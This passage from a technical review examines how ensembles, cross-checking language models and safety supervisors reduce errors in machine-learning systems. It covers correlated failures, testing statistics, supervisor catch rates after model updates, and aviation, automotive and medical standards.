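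The signal failed when both models lacked the same knowledge. When Qwen2.5 7B checked Mistral 7B on questions with a source text, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the signal's AUROC was 0.42, worse than chance. Mistral's own uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.85 on the same questions.

Comparing the two models' answers worked much better on school mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.90, although the second model has to write out a full answer. But the second model was often far more accurate than the first. In one pair, Qwen2.5 7B solved 90% of the problems and the model it checked solved 24%. A real system would use the better model's answer. Gorbett and Jana did not test a checker weaker than the model it checked, which is the case that matters when the primary model is already the best available.

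### Choosing models for their differences

If company names are a poor guide to diversity, designers could instead choose models by comparing how they write, as Tieman and Markou (2026) propose in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They collected 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models. The models ranged from the old GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.6, which was recent at the time but has since been replaced.

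Their measure relies on file compression. A compression program shortens a text by exploiting patterns in it, so two texts with similar patterns take up less space together. If *C*(*x*) is the compressed length of a text *x*, and *xy* is two texts joined together, the distance between them is

(*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))) / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))

Suppose two responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes. If they compress to 850 bytes together, the distance is 0.9, and if they compress to 600, it is 0.4. Longer responses and unusual characters also affect this distance, so Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes in each response, measured the distance again and removed the part they could predict from the shuffled texts. The remainder reflects how the models order and structure their text. The method works without an answer key, access to the models' weights or examples of the task the ensemble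 will perform.

They then selected the 200 most diverse of the 501,942 possible groups of five models. They compared these with random groups of equally accurate models on ten tests, including mathematics, science and general reasoning. A group gave an answer if at least three of its five models agreed.

| Per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse groups | 72.4 | 11.4 | 16.2 | 13.6% |
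| Equally accurate groups | 71.6 | 12.7 | 15.7 | 15.1% |

The diverse groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers and slightly more correct ones. Tieman and Markou report that the reduction in wrong answers holds at equal acceptance rates. This is convincing evidence that diversity can help, because the models were no more accurate and nobody had tuned the selection on the test questions. Groups chosen because their responses differed in meaning improved less.

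The advantage disappeared under a stricter rule that required four of the five models to agree. The diverse groups answered fewer questions under this rule, and their answers were no more likely to be right. Using diverse models with a strict agreement test would therefore make a system reject more answers without making the accepted ones more reliable.

### How both sets of findings can hold

A check can be good at finding errors and still miss many. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 300 of them wrong, and a second model disagrees with 200 of the wrong answers and 70 of the correct ones. The models then agree on 730 answers, 100 of which are wrong.

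| | Second model agrees | Second model disagrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Total | 730 | 270 | 1,000 |

Three quarters of the disagreements point to a real error. For a yes/no alarm like this, the AUROC is the average of the share of errors caught (67%) and the share of correct answers accepted (90%), which gives 0.78. That is better than any average for perplexity in Gorbett and Jana's study. But 100 of the 730 answers the models agree on are wrong, so the residual error is 13.7%. This check could accurately be presented as a success in a paper about error detection and as a failure in a paper about oversight.

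Kohli compared a panel with its best member, while Tieman and Markou compared diverse groups with other groups of the same accuracy. A diverse group can beat other groups and still lose to its own best model, particularly if the other members are much weaker. In Chen's trios, voting did badly when the members differed in quality and better when they were well matched.

Diversity can break up a wrong majority when only three of five models share a mistake, because replacing one of them may change the result. It helps much less on questions that nearly every available model gets wrong. In Tieman and Markou's experiment, the diverse groups gave 1.3 fewer wrong majority answers per 100 questions, but the number of questions that all five models got wrong fell by only 0.4 per 100. Those questions matter most for a strict agreement rule, which depends on at least one model being right.

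## How could such a system be shown to be safe enough?

Most of the checks described so far leave a residual error of between 1% and 20%. Safety-critical industries work with far smaller numbers. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) puts the fatality risk of commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights. These figures measure different things, since most wrong predictions don't cause an accident. But developers still have to show that accidents will be extremely rare, preferably before the system is widely used.

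### What testing without failures can show

If a system fails on each trial with probability *p*, it passes *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 3/*n*, this is about 5%. A system with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to pass every trial, so after *n* trials without a failure, 3/*n* is the 95% upper limit on the system's failure rate.

| Trials passed without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
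|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

The first row is consistent with the results of Knight and Leveson's 200 acceptance tests, where the worst program that passed had a failure rate of about 1%. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so a system that fails once needs 4.7 million trials to support a claimed failure rate of one in a million.

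*Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs* (Strigini, 2021) cites a calculation for cars by the research organisation RAND. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is about as safe, it would have to be driven 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Demonstrating the jet figure by the same rule would take about 27 million flights.

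The trials also have to be independent and representative. A camera recording 30 frames per second produces about three million frames in 28 hours, but successive frames are almost identical, so those hours may contain only a few hundred separate encounters with pedestrians. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) add that an assessment has to cover the car's interaction with its surroundings as well as its own imperfections. A car with a good record in one city may do worse in another where drivers pull out more abruptly.

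Simulators can supply millions of trials, but only of the faults they reproduce. Bloomfield and colleagues tested their self-driving golf cart both in a simulator and on rollers in a small laboratory. In the laboratory, the network often labelled a picture of a car, printed on a white panel, as a bed. A single brake command also brought the cart to a complete stop, even if the way ahead had cleared. Neither problem had appeared in the simulator. The simulator also ran too slowly to simulate the LiDAR in full, and its timing varied so much that engineers could not repeat a test exactly.

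### Why multiplying failure rates is unsafe

Developers can avoid most of this testing if they test two channels separately and multiply their failure rates. Suppose the channels are two networks and each passes 3,000 trials, which supports a failure rate of one in 1,000. If the networks fail independently, both fail on one input in a million, so 6,000 trials replace three million.

The formula for error correlation gives the joint failure rate if they don't fail independently.

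| Error correlation | Joint failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 101 |
| 1 | 1,000 |

A correlation of 0.1, lower than most of those measured in trained networks in earlier sections, makes joint failures about 100 times as common. Even a correlation of 0.001 doubles them. The 6,000 separate trials can't show which row applies, because they contain no joint failures. Without further evidence, the developers can conclude only that the joint failure rate is no higher than the better channel's rate, one in 1,000. To claim a lower rate, they have to test the two channels together or justify a limit on the dependence between them.

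### Does a supervisor avoid the problem?

Engineers have long distrusted claims about N-version programming but readily accept supervisors. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, attribute this to a belief that supervisors are simpler. A supervisor only has to check an answer, so it can be simpler than the primary model and seems unlikely to make the same mistakes. This suggests that one could again multiply two numbers, the rate at which the primary model creates hazards and the share of those hazards that the supervisor misses. Developers could then measure that share once and keep using it while they improve the primary model.

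This is flawed because the share depends on which hazards the primary model creates. Suppose a supervisor prevents 95% of crashes into stationary obstacles but only 20% of crashes with cars that cut in from the side. The table shows the effects of two possible updates to a driving network. All numbers are per million kilometres.

| | Original network | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards from stationary obstacles | 90 | 10 | 10 |
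| Hazards from cars cutting in | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| All hazards | 100 | 20 | 30 |
| Share the supervisor prevents | 87.5% | 57.5% | 45% |
| Crashes predicted from the original share | 12.5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| Actual crashes | 12.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 |

Both updates improve the network considerably and leave the supervisor unchanged. Update A makes the car safer, but the car still has more than three times as many crashes as the multiplication predicts. Update B removes 70% of the hazards but makes the car more dangerous, because it replaces hazards that the supervisor handles well with a smaller number that the supervisor handles badly.

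Popov and Strigini express this with the kind of model that Eckhardt and Lee used for redundant programs. Let θ(*x*) be the chance that the primary model fails in situation *x*, and *C*(*x*) the chance that the supervisor catches such a failure. Averaged over all situations, the chance of an uncaught failure is

E[θ(1 − *C*)] = E[θ] (1 − E[*C*]) − Cov(θ, *C*)

Using only the product on the right as an estimate leaves out the covariance. If the supervisor works best where the primary model fails most, the covariance is positive and the system is safer than estimated. If the supervisor is weakest there, the covariance is negative and the system is more dangerous than estimated. Developers rarely know the sign, so they can't treat the product as a cautious estimate. Popov and Strigini conclude that a supervisor's catch rate is meaningful only for a particular primary model, or at least a known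 range of them.

An update is certain to help only if it corrects some failures and introduces no new ones. Bloomfield and colleagues found that retraining a network-traffic classifier did not meet this condition, and that ensembles of retrained networks also acquire new faults.

The same reasoning limits *fault injection*, in which testers plant faults and count how many a supervisor catches. Popov and Strigini consider this sound for computer errors caused by cosmic rays, because testers can use stronger radiation of the same kind. For design faults, they know of no reason why planted faults should resemble real ones, and a change in the mix of faults could in principle move the catch rate anywhere between 0 and 1. Tests with artificial fog or blur have a similar weakness, because the errors they cause may differ from those that occur in real conditions.

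### An experiment with a learning driver

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) looked for this effect in a driving simulator. They trained a network to drive from camera images by trial and error, and saved it at five stages of training. The supervisor didn't use machine learning. It used two successive LiDAR measurements to estimate how fast the car was approaching an object, and braked if the distance left for braking was too short.

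Each version of the network drove in 2,400 scenarios without the supervisor until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed the same drives and allowed the supervisor to brake only in the last two seconds before each crash, so in this test the supervisor could prevent crashes but not cause them.

The table compares the two safest versions, the second and the fifth, at the four traffic levels. The figures are crashes per kilometre, except for the share prevented.

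| Traffic | Version 2 alone | Version 5 alone | Prevented, version 2 | Prevented, version 5 | Version 2 with supervisor | Version 5 with supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.50 | 0.29 | 76% | 57% | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 | 0.32 | 73% | 54% | 0.130 | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 | 0.51 | 75% | 60% | 0.173 | 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 | 0.55 | 74% | 60% | 0.192 | 0.220 |

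Version 5 crashed less often than version 2 at every traffic level without the supervisor, but more often with it. In ordinary traffic, the increase with the supervisor was only 4% and could easily be due to chance. With twice as many vehicles, version 5 caused 26% fewer crashes without the supervisor but 18% more with it. If the researchers had measured the supervisor's effect on version 2 and assumed it was the same for version 5, they would have underestimated version 5's crash rate by 39%.

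Training did help over the longer run. Between the first version and the fifth, crashes with the supervisor fell by almost half in ordinary traffic, although crashes without it fell by more than two thirds. The car crashed every few kilometres, which makes it very different from a commercial product, and the researchers used a single training run. They present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. That possibility is enough to refute a safety argument that treats the supervisor's catch rate as fixed. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must reassess the whole system after every change to the learned part.

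### Arguments that need fewer trials

Multiplication is valid in one special case, when one of the factors is the probability that the supervisor contains any faults at all. Suppose the primary model fails on one input in 1,000, and engineers are 99% sure that the supervisor has no faults. A fault-free supervisor catches every failure of the primary model, and the worst-case assumption is that a faulty one catches none. The probability that the system fails on an input is then at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. Hard inputs don't invalidate this calculation, because whether the supervisor has a fault is fixed by its design and doesn't vary between inputs.

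*Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) develops this argument. The two estimates are uncertain, and a single mistake, such as a misunderstood requirement, could make both too optimistic. The paper shows that engineers can account for this with a cautious limit based on only three estimates, and extends the method to a type of supervised system proposed for aircraft.

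The argument suits only very simple supervisors. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, consider a faultless machine-learning model unlikely, since testers find failures in such models too easily. That rules out using neural networks or learned detectors of unfamiliar inputs as the supervisor. Engineers may well be able to prove that a simple rule, such as a check on an aircraft's position, contains no programming error, but Dario and colleagues' check of this kind caught only 23% of the runway detector's errors. The multiplication works only if the supervisor's rule covers every dangerous failure and the program follows the rule perfectly.

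Engineers can also reduce the number of trials needed by counting evidence from before the tests. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, which Strigini and colleagues developed, engineers state only what they can justify, such as 90% confidence that the rate of fatal accidents is far below the limit. The method then assumes the worst case for everything they have not specified. In this example, it assigns the remaining 10% of the probability to a rate just above the limit, where tests are least likely to reveal that a car is unsafe.

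The odds that the car is safe start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. If the limit is *p* deaths per mile, a car with a death rate just above the limit has probability e^(−*pn*) of driving *n* miles without a death, so *n* miles without a death multiply the odds by e^(*pn*). Raising the odds by a factor of 19/9 takes 0.75/*p* miles instead of 3/*p*, or about 69 million miles instead of 275 million. But engineers who start with only 10% confidence need 5.1/*p* miles, or about 470 million, which is more than if they had ignored the earlier evidence.

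Since even 69 million miles is a lot, Strigini suggests the less demanding question of how likely a fatal accident is in the next period of use. If engineers are 90% confident that such accidents will practically never happen, then after one car-year without one, the chance of five more without one is at least about 94%. After those five, the six car-years of experience support another 30. A company could expand its fleet this way without ever proving a rate of one in 100 million.

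Both calculations assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Strigini adds that if a system keeps learning after release, somebody also has to show that the learning doesn't make the supervisor less effective. The experiment with the learning driver shows how learning can have that effect.

### What standards and regulators ask for

Both kinds of check fit into older *functional safety* standards, which deal with dangerous malfunctions in electronic systems. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) links supervisors to sections of IEC 61508, the general standard, and ISO 26262, the one for road vehicles, and links redundant networks to an architecture shown in ISO 26262. It treats a supervisor as protection for the whole system and redundant networks as a way to make one component's output more reliable.

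ISO/PAS 8800 deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. According to All About Industries' *Creating trust in AI driven vehicles*, it requires developers to combine several kinds of evidence, including requirements, data sets, test results, run-time safeguards and monitoring in operation, rather than rely on a single accuracy figure or final test report. In slides that predate its publication, Bondavalli (2024) lists questions the document raises, such as which safety measures developers should calculate and what values are acceptable. A developer who reports a residual error of 1% under full agreement must therefore still show why that is low enough for the intended use.

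The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been writing its rules for AI in stages. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. These cover systems that assist people or work with them. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal would apply them to each branch of aviation. In June 2026, the agency published Proposed Issue 03 of its technical guidance, the Concept Paper on AI, and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). This version adds reinforcement learning and *advanced automation*, in which the human user may be far away or absent. Both texts were still proposals that September, when EASA (2026) described them in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities.

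The paper describes the evidence applicants should provide and does not prescribe an ensemble or a supervisor. Applicants should define the conditions in which the system will work, test it in normal, abnormal and extreme cases, and explain how they will detect worse performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after release. They should provide more evidence when the risk is higher or people rely more on the output. For example, a software tool may need no separate approval if somebody fully and independently verifies all its output. An ensemble whose members make the same errors would hardly count as full verification.

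*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) lists *safety risk mitigation* as one of four parts of EASA's framework. In this part, applicants decide whether their evidence about the model's training and their ability to explain its behaviour are sufficient, or whether the system needs further protection. A supervisor could provide that protection, but the applicant would have to show how much risk it removes, which raises all the difficulties described above.

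In December 2024, the FDA finalised guidance on *predetermined change control plans* for medical devices. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes how it intends to change a model, how it will test each change and what effects it expects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. In draft guidance on AI-enabled devices from January 2025, the FDA also recommended plans for monitoring performance after release. A hospital that checks a purchased model with its own networks, as in the Stanford study, would need to know about every such change, because an improved model may make errors that the hospital's networks are worse at catching.

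The National Academies concluded in 2025 that guidance had progressed but that the field still needed new standards, regulations and testing methods.

### Running the system

A correct alarm is useless if it comes too late. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. One processor running five ensemble members in turn takes five times as long as it would with one member. Running them in parallel avoids most of the delay but requires more hardware and power. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2025), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, therefore want supervisors to predict safety violations with little delay and a moderate amount of computation. Tests should include these delays, as Terrosi and colleagues did when they counted a crash as the supervisor's failure even if the supervisor had detected the obstacle but braked too late.

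Delay also limits how far designers can reduce false alarms. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the golf cart that stopped at a single brake command should react only after several in a row. If a car's supervisor runs ten times per second and the car waits for three brake commands in a row, it travels another 2.8 metres at 50 km/h before it brakes.

A single fault can also disable the ensemble members and the supervisor together if they share a processor, a power supply or a camera, however different the networks are. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend sensors from different manufacturers on separate channels, and a testing team independent of the developers. They cite the North American blackout of 2003, in which backup systems failed in the same way as the primary ones because they were too similar.

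The fallback needs its own safety assessment. Hard braking can cause rear-end crashes, which Terrosi and colleagues describe as frequent in road tests of some self-driving cars. They add that a network might learn bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely but that trigger the supervisor to brake partway through. Safety gain, as Guerin and colleagues define it, would be negative if such interventions did more harm than good. Handing over to a person isn't automatically safe either. EASA's conference paper warns that a human "in the loop" is not enough without a clear role, training and a workable way to take over, and with advanced automation there may be nobody to hand over to.

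After updating an ensemble member, the primary model or the supervisor, developers can replay recorded inputs from earlier tests through the whole system. Besides measuring average accuracy, they should count new errors, errors all members now share and errors the supervisor no longer catches. Some supervisors also need rebuilding. For example, the boxes in Dario and colleagues' runway system describe the internal values of one trained network, and retraining changes those values. Replaying works well for single images, but an updated driving network takes different actions and so meets different situations. It also needs testing in new simulated or real drives.

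Between updates, operators can use the agreement rate to detect changes in the inputs. In the earlier example, the members disagreed on 680 of 10,000 predictions. If each prediction were independent, 19 out of 20 batches of that size would have between about 630 and 730 disagreements, so a batch with 800 would justify an investigation. Real batches vary more because the weather and the time of day change, so operators should base their limits on past batches from similar conditions.

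A drop in disagreement also deserves attention, because an update may have made the members more alike instead of more accurate. To find out which happened, operators can regularly have people check a random sample of the predictions that the system accepted. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 checked predictions with no errors limit the residual error rate to 1%, and 3,000 limit it to 0.1%.

Strigini proposes another indicator, a reliable record of how often the supervisor has to act and how it responds. The number of interventions alone could mislead. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the learning driver created 26% fewer situations that required the supervisor after its extra training, but the number of crashes rose. To notice this, operators have to record how each situation ended, including those in which the supervisor did nothing.
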